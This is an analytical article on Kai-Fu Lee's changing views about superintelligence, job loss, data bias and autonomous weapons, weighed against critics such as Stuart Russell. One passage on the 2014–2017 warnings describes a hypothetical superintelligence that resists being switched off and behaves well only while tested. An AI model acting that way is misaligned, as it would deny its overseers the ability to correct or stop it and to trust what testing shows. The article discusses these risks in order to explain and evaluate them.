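# Kai-Fu Lee's views on AI risk, superintelligence and autonomous weapons

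## Kai-Fu Lee and the debate he entered

Kai-Fu Lee (born in Taipei in 1961) is a computer scientist, investor and author who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s, first in the United States and later mostly in China. Western readers know him mainly for *AI Superpowers* (2018), a book on the rivalry between the two countries. He has also spoken about the harm AI might do since at least 2017. Before ChatGPT, he thought that machines far more intelligent than people were many decades away, and that job losses and the misuse of data deserved attention sooner. In 2021 he called weapons that choose their own targets the AI application that most clearly threatens humanity. He has since revised some of these views because AI advanced faster than he had predicted.

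Lee came to AI by using data to work on one well-defined task, speech recognition. His 1988 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University was on Sphinx, a program that turned speech into text. Earlier programs generally required speakers to train them on their own voices, keep to a small vocabulary or pause between words. Sphinx required none of these, which Lee achieved by fitting statistical models to recordings instead of relying on rules that linguists had written.

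After working at Apple and Silicon Graphics, he went to Beijing in 1998 as founding director of Microsoft Research China, and from 2005 to 2009 he ran Google China. In *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025), a lecture for Stanford University's US-Asia Technology Management Center, he said that about two-thirds of the people he had hired at Google left for start-ups, and that he decided to follow them. In 2009 he founded the venture-capital firm now named Sinovation Ventures. In 2023 he founded 01.AI to build large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT. He said he had thought he was too old for a start-up but could not stay out of this one.

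*AI Superpowers* argued that Chinese companies had stopped copying American ones and would do very well at applying AI because of driven entrepreneurs, government support and abundant user data. *AI 2041* (2021), which Lee wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan, pairs ten short stories with Lee's essays on the technology in them. Lee told the Stanford audience that he would not publish it today, because he had wanted to persuade people that a very different future was coming, and by 2025 they believed it. He still thought its questions about deepfakes, bias and lost jobs were worth asking. He published another book in 2026.

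### What Lee funds and what he sells

Lee invests in AI and sells it. Sinovation, which his Stanford host described as a $3 billion fund, made its first AI investment in 2011 and now puts most of its money in AI. Its holdings include a company that supplies AI to factories and a trading firm where, by Lee's account, engineers build one model that does all the trading.

Lee says that 01.AI had the best open-source model within about six months of its founding and the strongest model in China within about fourteen. He then stopped building large models because he saw no prospect of raising the billion dollars that the next ones would cost. Most of the people who trained 01.AI's models and ran its computing moved to the Chinese technology group Alibaba in January 2025, according to *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026), a report by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 on a speech Lee gave to his staff. Semafor's *Chinese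 startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026) reports that Lee has also attributed the change to the "DeepSeek moment", when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek shocked the industry with its cheap, strong models. The dates fit this explanation only loosely, because 01.AI announced the transfer on January 2, before DeepSeek released R1, the model that caused the shock, on January 20.

The company now builds data software for large organisations around open-weight models, which anyone may download and adapt. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* that half of its business is outside China. Lee does much of the selling. 宋 (2026), in *对话李开复*, an interview with him, reports that he met more than a hundred chief executives in a year and sits on Kazakhstan's council for AI development. In 2025 the company took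 orders worth about 500 million yuan and had audited revenue of half that. By May 2026 its order book had passed 1.5 billion yuan.

01.AI aims to list its shares in Hong Kong in 2027, but it must first unwind an offshore holding structure. Lee gave his staff that target in May 2026 and repeated it to Bloomberg in July. The Standard's *Lee Kai-fu's AI unicorn eyes HK IPO next year* quotes him: "We're aiming for 2027, after the fiscal year-end." On October 30, the finance site 金融界 reported in *杭州国资数亿元入局，李开复的零一万物加速冲刺IPO* (2026) that state investors in Hangzhou had put in several hundred million yuan. 01.AI was then still raising money ahead of a listing and still aiming for 2027.

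All this gives Lee a stake in some of his claims. If superintelligence is far away and AI will meanwhile create great wealth, governments have less reason to slow the industry he makes his living from. He also gains when people accept that the American race to build ever larger models is poor value, since his company left that race and builds on what others release. His complaints about the internet giants serve his interests only in part. Curbs on their use of data would help the start-ups he funds. But he also told the Stanford audience how much Chinese chief executives like the idea of recording every company meeting to learn who has good ideas and who obstructs progress, and a strict privacy law would be awkward for anyone selling that sort of insight.

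His warnings of mass unemployment are harder to explain by self-interest. They may advertise the power of AI products, but they also invite taxes, rules and public anger. A ban on autonomous weapons would not obviously profit Sinovation or 01.AI. But 虎嗅网's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026) points out that customers buy from 01.AI mainly because they trust Lee himself. His standing as a sober public voice on AI is therefore worth money to him, whatever he says. His motives cannot settle whether he is right, but his forecasts of the pace of AI can now be checked against the record.

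### The terms

Narrow AI performs well in one domain but cannot apply its skill to others. Sphinx was narrow, and so was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017 but could only play Go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, though Lee later adopted his own definition. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field.

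An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. AI might pose one in two ways. The first is misuse, in which people use AI for bad ends, such as a government sending drones to hunt its opponents. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Lee has mostly worried about misuse. The distinction matters because laws and treaties can sometimes restrain people, while loss of control is largely an unsolved engineering problem.

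### A network that predicts loan repayment

When Lee first spoke about these dangers, the excitement in AI came from deep learning, a method that adjusts the numbers in large neural networks to fit examples. For example, a bank might have records of 100,000 past loans. Each record shows whether the borrower repaid and lists twenty facts about them, such as income, debts and years in their current job.

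The network takes in the twenty numbers. Each of the 64 units in its first layer multiplies them by its own weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A second layer of 64 units does the same with the outputs of the first. A final unit turns the second layer's outputs into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability *p* that the borrower will repay. "Deep" refers to the stack of layers. Even this small network has 5,569 adjustable numbers, and since they start out random, its first estimates are worthless.

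To improve them, the bank needs an objective function, the measure that training is meant to raise or lower. A common choice is a penalty of −ln *p* for each borrower who repaid and −ln(1 − *p*) for each who did not, averaged over all loans. Suppose the network gives Ana 0.9 and she repaid, for a penalty of 0.11, and gives Ben 0.8 and he defaulted, for a penalty of 1.61. The average is 0.86. The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that average, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. After many rounds, Ana may be at 0.85 and Ben at 0.5, which brings the average down to 0.43. Ana's estimate can get a little worse because the program adjusts the weights only to lower the average.

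Anything the bank leaves out of the formula therefore doesn't affect the result. Suppose a factory closed and many people in one district defaulted. Marking down everyone from that district, including people with safe jobs, lowers the penalty, and the formula has no term for fairness.

The example also shows why such systems need so much data. If the network learns only from Ana and Ben, countless settings of its 5,569 weights will match the record perfectly, and nearly all of them will be useless for a third borrower. The network might separate the two by age or by any other coincidental difference. These coincidences average out only over many thousands of loans.

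The model's skill also doesn't transfer, because its weights all relate to those twenty facts and that one question. It can't take an X-ray as input, and it would need retraining for borrowers in another country, where the same income means something different. In an online talk during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College (清华大学苏世民书院) summarised, Lee listed dependence on data and difficulty working across domains among AI's limits. Large language models have since greatly reduced the second limit.

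Then Ben asks why the bank refused him a new loan. The bank can print all 5,569 numbers and every step of the arithmetic, but none of it gives Ben a reason he could understand or dispute. Staff can raise his income in the record and see how the estimate changes, but the effect of income depends on his debts, his job and everything else in the record. The difficulty of saying why a trained system reached a given decision is called opacity.

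### The warnings of 2014 to 2017

The loan network can treat people unfairly, but it threatens nobody's existence. Some researchers fear the same gap between the measure and what people want in a system far more capable than its makers. Its builders would give it a goal that, like the bank's formula, leaves out most of what people care about. A superintelligence would find ways to reach the goal that nobody had foreseen, and would have no reason to spare anything left out. It would also have reason to prevent people from switching it off, since that would hinder almost any goal. None of this would require fear or malice. In an answer reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, the physicist Stephen Hawking compared people to ants whose anthill an engineer may flood for a hydroelectric project without bearing them any ill will. Sceptics reply that engineers would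 notice and correct a badly aimed system long before it held such power. Those who worry doubt this, since a clever enough system could behave well for as long as people were testing it.

Hawking did much to bring this argument to the public. In May 2014, he and other scientists wrote in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That December he told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because a machine able to redesign itself would improve at an ever faster rate, while people are limited by slow biological evolution. The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also quotes Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected full AI within a few decades but thought people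 would stay in charge for a good while.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was blunter. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*). In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). He wanted governments to act early because he thought it would be too late by the time they reacted to a disaster. People questioned Musk's motives, as they did Lee's. According to WNCW's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017), critics thought Musk cared more about polishing his brand than about saving the world.

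Lee encountered Hawking's version of the warning directly at the Global Mobile Internet Conference in Beijing on April 27, 2017, where Hawking spoke by video. *霍金最新演讲* (2017), published by the Chinese science magazine 知识分子, gives the full text. Hawking listed self-driving cars, lethal autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs as short-term dangers. In the long term, he most feared the loss of control over superintelligent systems, and he said the existing tools for steering AI were inadequate to prevent it. His short-term list contains nearly everything Lee would go on to warn about, but the two men differed over how much weight the loss of control deserved, and how soon.

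The organisers had collected questions for Hawking, and Lee asked how to restrain large internet companies. He wrote that these companies profit from violating their users' privacy, cannot discipline themselves and leave start-ups without data, and that restraining humans is harder than restraining AI. Hawking answered that any use of personal information should be banned, and that unbreakable encryption would help, though the security services would object.

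Lee also gave a talk at the conference about how scientists could found AI companies, according to 创新工场, Sinovation's Chinese-language site. CGTN's *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017) reports that in the talk he granted that AI might one day destroy humanity, but thought this was still far away given the current level of technology, and asked his listeners to focus on nearer problems.

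## 2017 to 2021: distant superintelligence, nearer harms

In June 2017, two months after the Beijing conference, Lee made the same case to American readers in a New York Times essay, *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*. He called the prospect of machines controlling people interesting but "not pressing", because it might not arise "for hundreds of years, if ever", and spent most of the essay on jobs and wealth. In *The Art of AI*, a Project Syndicate interview from around the start of 2020, he explained more fully why he thought superintelligence was so distant.

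### Why Lee thought superintelligence was far off

Lee argued that existing technology could not produce superintelligence, because nobody knew an algorithm for AGI or a clear engineering route to it. He also said superintelligence could not come about by accident. Self-driving cars that run on deep learning, for example, would not suddenly wake up and realise that they could band together into a superintelligent network.

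Lee thought AGI would take a series of scientific breakthroughs, each at least as large as deep learning. He listed what was missing: learning in several domains, learning that does not depend on any domain, understanding natural language, common sense, planning, and learning from a small number of examples. Emotionally intelligent robots might also need self-awareness, humour, love, empathy and a sense of beauty. He did not rule out these breakthroughs, but he believed that "we are still many decades away from the real thing".

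The claim that nobody knew how to build superintelligence was a fair description of 2020. It is weaker as a forecast, because people who don't know how to build something can't know how long it will take. Few of those who feared superintelligence expected cars to become conscious. Hawking, for example, worried about what would happen if researchers succeeded in building superintelligence.

Lee's standard for AGI also shifted. In 2017 he defined general AI as self-aware programs that could, among other things, feel emotions. In January 2019, in CBS News' *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*, he said AGI would not come "within the next 30 years, and possibly never". Asked what was so insurmountable, he spoke of the sanctity of the soul and of love and compassion that computation could not explain. But a machine doesn't need a soul, love or compassion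 to outwit people. Lee made much the same point in a 2019 interview with Zuckerman, *Kai-Fu Lee on the Power of A.I. to Transform Humanity*, when he observed that AlphaGo felt no happiness at beating Ke Jie. The version he gave Project Syndicate is better because it treats emotional intelligence as a step beyond AGI.

AGI's distance also mattered to Lee's argument in *AI Superpowers*. His case for China rested on AI having moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. The algorithms were well known, he said in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, so speed, execution, capital and data now mattered most. If another discovery like deep learning had been close, the advantage would have returned to the country with the best researchers, which he thought was the United States.

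By the time Lee wrote *AI 2041* with Chen, OpenAI had released GPT-3 (2020), a large language model trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. It could write essays, answer questions and pick up some new tasks from a few examples, an ability that had been on Lee's list. Lee predicted that "tens of thousands of smart developers" would create apps on its successors, and he quotes this prediction in the book's paperback edition.

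He still did not expect AGI by 2041. In a passage that Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes* reproduces, he named creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking, emotions and consciousness as problems on which researchers had made little progress. He no longer listed language or learning from few examples. He thought the remaining problems would probably need a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning, which he considered unlikely within twenty years because the field had produced only one in over sixty.

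One breakthrough in sixty years is too little evidence to predict when all twelve would arrive. At that rate, there would be a third of a breakthrough by 2041 and all twelve would take 720 years, but Lee did not draw that conclusion. The rate could also change, and Lee himself estimated that AI researchers had about a trillion times more computing power than when he started. One discovery might also provide several of the missing abilities, as deep learning had improved speech recognition, image recognition and Go playing.

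Lee's account of deep learning weakens the argument further. He told Zuckerman that researchers were already discussing the algorithms in the 1980s, but computers were too slow and storage too expensive for them to work well. If the one great breakthrough was largely an old idea that needed bigger machines, still bigger machines might achieve some of what Lee expected only from new ideas. His method also made this hard for him to foresee. He says in the book's introduction that he avoids predicting fundamental breakthroughs and mostly extrapolates from existing technology, so the book would have left out AGI whether or not it was near.

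### Russell's reply

Even if Lee was right about the date, that would not mean work on the danger could wait, because when to start also depends on how long a solution takes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point in October 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He was answering Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, who had compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell asked whether people would wait until 2068 to start on a solution if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069.

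For example, if superintelligence is forty years away and finding a reliable way to control it would take thirty, the work has to begin within ten years. If finding one could take anywhere from ten to sixty years, even work started now may finish too late. Lee's argument considers only how far away superintelligence is. Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments were spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He instead compared AI development to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

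Lee's premises offer an answer, though he did not spell it out. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and engineers have some idea of how to deflect it. But if AGI depends on several discoveries that nobody has made, safety methods designed for the networks of 2019 might be useless for it. This is a good reason to doubt that early work would achieve much. Russell, however, located the fault in the existing approach he called the "standard model" of AI, in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Researchers could study that fault and try to replace the model without knowing what AGI would look like.

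Lee also questioned the credentials of those warning about AI, complaining in *AI 2041* that most "thought leaders" on AI were experts in business, physics or politics. He named nobody. The description fits Musk and Hawking, but not Russell or the computing pioneers Russell cites as having raised concerns, including Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky.

Lee also objected that talk of AGI frightened people unnecessarily. Parsons (2021), in *Twenty Years From Now*, reports his belief that too much negativity could be self-fulfilling. Russell took the opposite view, using nuclear power as his example. He argued that accidents such as Chernobyl had held the industry back, so people who point out how a reactor could fail are helping it.

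Lee can still defend his order of priorities for governments, because a labour ministry facing millions of unemployed drivers has more urgent problems than AGI. But his argument gives no good reason to neglect research on controlling AGI, since having a few hundred researchers work on it would not reduce help for the drivers.

### Jobs and wealth

In 2017, Lee described AI as "a spreadsheet on steroids", a tool that uses data from one domain to make decisions in the service of one goal. He expected such tools to replace bank tellers, telemarketers, traders, paralegals and radiologists, and later, through robots and self-driving vehicles, factory workers and drivers. Unlike the Industrial Revolution, which replaced artisans with assembly-line workers, he thought AI would eliminate jobs without replacing them, and the profits would go to the companies that made or adopted it. He gave the example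 of a lender that could issue 30 million loans a year with almost no human involvement, and mentioned that his firm had invested in such a lender.

He expected most of this money to go to the United States and China, because success in AI leads to more success. A company with more data makes a better product, which brings in more data and attracts talented people, who improve the product again. Other countries would have displaced workers but few AI profits to tax. Lee thought that to avoid poverty they would have to become economic dependents of whichever of the two countries supplied their AI, accepting welfare subsidies in return for letting its companies keep profiting from their people. This last step is the weakest part of his argument, because a government can try to tax what foreign companies earn from its residents, and Lee did not explain why that would fail.

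In 2018 Lee told IEEE Spectrum that about half the world's jobs were in danger, though it was debatable whether they would go in 15, 20 or 30 years. His better-known figure comes from the CBS interview, where he said AI would displace about 40% of jobs within 15 years, or by about 2034. When interviewer Scott Pelley repeated that 40% "will be displaced", Lee corrected him, saying, "I would say displaceable." Moments later he allowed that it might take 25 years. Before the broadcast, Reisinger (2019) reported in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* that Lee believed robots would replace 40% of the world's jobs.

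Under the corrected forecast, a job is displaceable once a machine can do it, though the worker may keep it for years if the machine is expensive, the law requires a person or customers object. Employment figures alone therefore could not refute the forecast. Lee still expected competition to force companies to automate, because a running system costs little beyond servers, electricity and bandwidth. He also thought past revolutions were a poor guide because AI would bring change faster. Electricity had spread over a century, which gave people time to invent new jobs, while AI would leave them about one generation.

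Lee thought a job's exposure to automation depended mainly on two things. The first was whether the work repeated a single task that a machine could optimise, as in telemarketing, truck driving, fruit picking or washing dishes. Work that called for creativity, strategy or knowledge from several fields, such as a trial lawyer's, was safer. The second was how much the work depended on human contact, which protected social workers and people who care for the elderly. The line between safe and exposed jobs was not sharp. In 2017 he counted bartenders among the safer workers, but in 2019 he expected automation to reach waiters.

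Lee did not think governments could avoid the problem by slowing AI down. He argued that if the United States held back self-driving trucks to protect drivers, Chinese companies would test theirs, gather the data and eventually export a better product. He instead proposed taxing the winners heavily and spending the money on retraining and on what he called "service jobs of love", such as accompanying an old person to the doctor or mentoring in an orphanage.

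This is also why he resisted a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In 2017 he favoured a "conditional" version for people in financial need who trained for new work or spent a set number of hours caring for others. By 2018 he was mainly concerned that a basic income would not replace what people get from a job besides money. If the government took away the job and sent a cheque, he told IEEE Spectrum, some people would happily retire, but many would feel that their lives had no meaning, and depression, drug abuse and suicide could follow. Asia Society's *Why a Leading AI Expert Is So Optimistic About Humanity's Future* reports that he preferred to subsidise modestly paid work such as teaching. A fictional story about jobs in *AI 2041* illustrates his fear by imagining a basic income that fails in this way, with many suicides and a fight in Congress over repeal.

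One of Lee's favourite examples of how the new jobs might work was medicine. AI would make the diagnosis and choose the treatment, while a person with about four years of training would listen to the patient, explain and reassure. Patients would get far more than five minutes each, so clinics would need more staff, though these workers would cost less than today's doctors.

The plan would be politically difficult because it needs high taxes and lasting public support for work that the market pays badly. Lee conceded that many people would retrain for the wrong job and lose that one too. The plan also depends on his list of what AI cannot do. If machines learned to plan, use language and reason across domains, trial lawyers would be no safer than telemarketers, and Lee's advice to workers would fail along with his forecast about AGI.

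### "The Golden Elephant"

*The Golden Elephant* (Chen, 2021), the first story in *AI 2041*, is about personal data and decisions that nobody can easily question. Nayana is a teenager in Mumbai whose mother signs the family up with Ganesh Insurance. In return for access to the family's data, the company's AI keeps adjusting their premium and sends them advice through several apps. Much of the advice is good. Nayana's father gives up smoking and drives more carefully, her grandparents remember their medicine, and her little brother gets fewer sweets.

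Then Nayana falls for a classmate, Sahej, and lets the company read her social media account, hoping for advice. The apps start to interrupt her whenever she looks at his page. When she phones him, the family's premium goes up by 0.73 rupees. Sahej explains that his school conceals his surname because it would reveal his low caste, but the AI doesn't need the surname, or even a definition of caste. "All it needs is its users' history," he says. The company has set it to get premiums as low as possible, and people in his position have long been poorer and lived in less healthy places.

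Chen gives no formula, but a simple invented one fits. Suppose past records suggest that a household like the one Nayana might form with Sahej costs 7,300 rupees more to insure. If her phone call raises the estimated chance of that household by one in ten thousand, the expected cost rises by 0.73 rupees. The system has picked up caste from addresses, purchases, friendships and illnesses, although caste appears nowhere in the calculation. A lender's network might similarly mark down everyone in a district where a factory had closed.

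Ganesh Insurance also acts on its predictions by steering its customers, which the loan network could not do. When the apps discourage Nayana from seeing Sahej, or warn people like her away from the area where he lives, they help keep the castes apart, so future records will show the same divisions as the old ones. Deleting caste from the data would not prevent this. The insurer could add a penalty for treating castes differently, but to calculate it, the insurer would need to know each customer's caste, which Sahej's school is trying to conceal.

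In his technical commentary, Lee attributed the problem to "the simplicity of the objective function" and to pursuing a single goal without regard to side effects. He used social media as his real-world example, telling Zuckerman that a system built to maximise the minutes people spend on Facebook's News Feed ignores whether it makes them more biased. In GZERO Media's *The future of artificial intelligence with tech CEO Kai-Fu Lee*, he said that the companies can hardly help themselves because they have a knob they can turn to get more of people's time, which becomes money.

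Russell called this fault the standard model and also used social media to illustrate it. Lee therefore accepted half of the argument for taking superintelligence seriously, which is that people give machines objectives that leave out things they care about, and the machines pursue those objectives anyway. He doubted that such a machine would soon be too capable to stop. Nayana can ignore the alerts and walk on with Sahej, and her mother could cancel the policy. Russell argued that a far more capable system would foresee and prevent such moves.

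The shared fault also seems to weaken some of Lee's reassurances. He told Zuckerman that AI is a tool that follows the objective people set and has no desire to control anyone. Ganesh Insurance's AI fits that description exactly. In *AI 2041* he blamed the harms of AI on people who use it "maliciously or carelessly", but nobody at the insurer need be malicious, and even a careful engineer might not think of caste.

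Lee preferred technical remedies for the misuse of data. He wrote in Next Big Idea Club's *AI 2041* that the best answer to deaths from electricity was the circuit breaker, not a ban. For AI, he recommended federated learning, which keeps personal data on the user's phone or in the hospital. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights, which a central computer combines into a better model. Lee also wanted governments to introduce "strategic regulation".

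Federated learning makes it harder for a company to leak or sell raw data, but it doesn't change the AI's objective. In Chen's story, Ganesh Insurance already promises federated learning, and Nayana likens the promise to a farmer telling a turkey, a week before Thanksgiving, that it is safe. The AI can still learn caste from data that never leaves her phone.

In his commentary in *AI 2041*, Lee relies more on rules and professional habits to address bias and opacity. He wanted companies to disclose where they use AI, engineers to learn ethical principles, and model-training software to test for unfair data. He also proposed auditing companies that attract enough complaints. An audit could have helped in Nayana's case even if nobody could explain the model's weights, since an inspector can compare how the system treats similar customers from different castes. Someone would need the power to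 demand that comparison, and Lee was inconsistent about who should have it. In 2017 he told Hawking that the internet giants could not discipline themselves. When Project Syndicate later asked who should set moral standards for self-driving cars, he expected industry to shape them over time.

He said less about governments that misuse data. The CBS programme showed the face-recognition system of Face++, a company he had invested in, identifying what moved on a street. Pelley then asked about governments that might use AI to control their people and crush dissent. Lee replied that his firm did not invest in that area and had not studied the problem deeply.

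## 2021: autonomous weapons as a third revolution in warfare

Lee was far more outspoken about weapons than about surveillance. His essay *The Third Revolution in Warfare*, which he adapted from *AI 2041*, appeared in The Atlantic on September 11, 2021, the twentieth anniversary of the 9/11 attacks. He ended it by calling autonomous weapons the use of AI that most threatens humanity and most offends morality.

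Lee used "autonomous weapon" to mean one capable of "searching for, deciding to engage, and obliterating another human life" with no human involvement. His real-world example was the Harpy, an Israeli drone that flies to an area, hunts for certain targets and blows them up. Its manufacturer also describes it as fully autonomous, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the Harpy hunts radars, so it fits the usual definition (a weapon that finds, selects and attacks a target without a human decision) better than Lee's, which requires a human victim. His other example came from the short film *Slaughterbots*, in which bird-sized drones seek out particular people and kill them.

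The phrase in Lee's title predates his essay. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) said people had already described autonomous weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. The institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), written by founders of robotics and AI companies, said the weapons "threaten to become" that revolution. The published signatories include Musk and the founders of two Chinese companies, but not Lee. By 2021, Lee was stating as fact that the weapons were the third revolution. Kenneth Payne, who studies military strategy, was skeptical of such language. Two months after Lee's essay, he told the Carnegie Council (2021) that there is always a revolution happening in strategic studies and that people always have a book to sell.

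### Lee's argument

Lee began with the price, writing that an experienced hobbyist could build a drone like those in the film for less than $1,000. At $1,000 each, 10,000 drones would cost $10 million, and he thought such a swarm could "wipe out half a city". If each drone killed one person and none failed, 10,000 people would die. That is more than three times the death toll of September 11, but it is half the population only in a city of 20,000. In a talk that October for the Computer History Museum, Lee added that only large countries could once afford nuclear weapons, while many more countries could join an arms race in autonomous weapons.

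Attackers also risk much less by sending an autonomous drone than by carrying out a suicide bombing, which few people are willing to do. Armies know how to hold a soldier responsible for a wrongful killing, but if a machine picks the wrong target, the fault might lie with the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. Lee saw the same uncertainty when a self-driving car runs over a pedestrian, and feared that it would let aggressors escape punishment for war crimes.

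Lee also worried that autonomous weapons could target people precisely. A weapon that recognises faces, gaits or phone signals can kill one person in a crowd or everyone who belongs to a particular group, so he thought the same technology could be used for assassination and genocide.

"Quantum Genocide", a story in *AI 2041*, is about this danger. A rogue computer scientist in Munich seeks revenge on the world and uses drones to kill business leaders and other prominent people. Lee likened him to the Unabomber, the American who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. A reviewer for 3M called the story a cautionary tale in which a Kazakh hacker saves the world from genocide.

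Lee then argued that in a war between states, autonomous weapons would fight faster than people can follow. Because AI lacks common sense and cannot reason across domains, they would not understand the consequences of their actions. A drone might correctly identify a warship without recognizing that sinking it could start a nuclear war. These shortcomings alarmed Lee in weapons, although they had reassured him when he wrote about superintelligence.

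Lee's last argument was that deterrence would be weaker against autonomous weapons. He thought it had kept nuclear weapons in check because any country that used them first would expect to be destroyed in return. A surprise attack by autonomous weapons might be impossible to trace, so the attacker would have less to fear. The attacker might also be a terrorist group with no territory to strike back at.

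Lee acknowledged that autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives by fighting in their place and protect people against assassins. A responsible army could also use AI to avoid hitting civilians, children and its own troops, much as a car can brake for a driver who has not seen an obstacle. But Lee thought the harms far outweighed these benefits. His strongest objection was moral, because nearly every ethical and religious tradition requires serious justification for taking a life.

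Lee called the danger from autonomous weapons existential, although it requires no superintelligence. Drones alone are unlikely to wipe out humanity. If each drone killed one person, killing everyone on Earth would take more than eight billion drones, which would cost more than $8 trillion at Lee's price of $1,000 each. His claim is more plausible if the drones start a nuclear war, so it depends mostly on his argument about escalation.

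### The attack in Caracas

To show that the danger had already arrived, Lee wrote that "one such drone" had nearly killed the president of Venezuela in 2018. On August 4 of that year, two drones carrying explosives flew towards Nicolás Maduro as he spoke at an outdoor event in Caracas, but he was unhurt. BusinessLIVE's *Maduro's assassination attempt shows how lethal drones can be* (2018) reported that radio jamming sent one drone into an apartment building, while the other exploded over guardsmen and injured seven.

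People flew these drones remotely, unlike slaughterbots. Vice's *Remember When Someone Tried to Assassinate the Venezuelan President Using Explosive Drones?* discusses them as remotely piloted aircraft, and *Inside the August plot to kill Maduro with drones* (Paton Walsh, Gallón and colleagues, 2019) reports that the plotters had practised flying them in the Colombian countryside. If jamming did divert one, it was also relying on a radio signal. The model sold for about £4,000, according to Verdict, several times Lee's figure. The attack is good evidence that a small group can buy the means of an assassination attempt online, but it provides little evidence about machines that select their own targets.

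The Maduro case also bears on whether such attacks are untraceable. DroneDJ's *Analysis supports claim drones were used in assassination attempt of President Maduro* reports that investigators at Bellingcat, who work from public photographs and videos, concluded that two drones had attacked but could not say who sent them. Yet within days the authorities had detained six people, and a former police chief had told Reuters that he helped organise the operation. The next year another man told Paton Walsh and colleagues that he had organised it with army defectors and others.

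Even a small chance of discovery can deter an attack. Suppose a government would gain 10 points from killing a rival abroad but lose 100 if the rival's country found out and retaliated. It does better to hold back whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in ten. Lee's argument therefore requires attacks that are almost impossible to trace. That is hardest to achieve with the large swarms he feared most, because many people have to build, move and launch them. A lone fanatic like the one in "Quantum Genocide" may not care whether anyone catches him, but the threat of nuclear retaliation never deterred such people either.

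A wrong guess about the attacker may be the greater danger. After the Caracas attack, Maduro blamed a long list of enemies. If a government with nuclear weapons did the same after a swarm attack, it might retaliate against an uninvolved country.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

Lee expected swarms to become "virtually unstoppable". He quoted Russell's 2015 prediction, reported by eeNews Europe, that millions of autonomous weapons would leave people "utterly defenseless". The war in Ukraine has since tested parts of these predictions. Mark Milley, formerly the highest-ranking American officer, and Eric Schmidt, a former Google CEO, described thousands of drones over the battlefield, some with software that avoids obstacles and identifies possible targets (Milley and Schmidt, 2024, *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*).

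The war in Ukraine supports Lee on cost, since both sides use cheap drones in huge numbers, but so far it doesn't support him on defence. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in early 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. At that rate, only 2,000 to 4,000 of Lee's 10,000 drones would arrive, and each arrival would cost $2,500 to $5,000, which is still a small fraction of the price of a tank.

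But these drones have pilots, and jamming the radio link is a common way to stop them. A drone that can find its own target doesn't need the link, so more effective jamming gives armies more reason to do without the pilot. Today's failure rate may therefore be a poor guide to how well the weapons Lee had in mind would work.

### Three remedies

Lee considered three ways to avoid disaster. One was to require a human decision for every killing. He objected that autonomous weapons are fast and precise largely because no human is involved, so a country determined to win would refuse to give up that advantage. The rule would also be hard to enforce and easy to evade, and even if everyone obeyed it, the result would depend on the judgement of whoever made the decision.

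He was more hopeful about a ban. He thought the bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons had worked, and the main obstacle he saw was that the United States, Britain and Russia considered a ban premature. But if anyone can order the parts and download the software, as his example of the hobbyist suggests, a treaty will not stop a terrorist. It could still stop governments from mass-producing such weapons, which would leave fewer to reach the black market.

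The remaining option was regulation, and Lee asked how anyone would define an autonomous weapon or check for violations. These are good questions, but they apply to a ban too, since governments cannot prohibit something they have not defined. For the distant future, he imagined countries agreeing to fight only with robots or only in software, though he admitted that such solutions were hard to picture. It is also hard to see why a country that lost such a contest would surrender while it still had soldiers or nuclear weapons.

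Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, shares Lee's fear of how fast such weapons act. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he asked how anyone would end a war "happening at superhuman speeds". But in his book *Army of None* (2018) he doubted that a ban on all autonomous weapons would succeed. Many armed forces already rely on automatic defences against missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, and it is hard to verify what the software in a rival's weapons can do.

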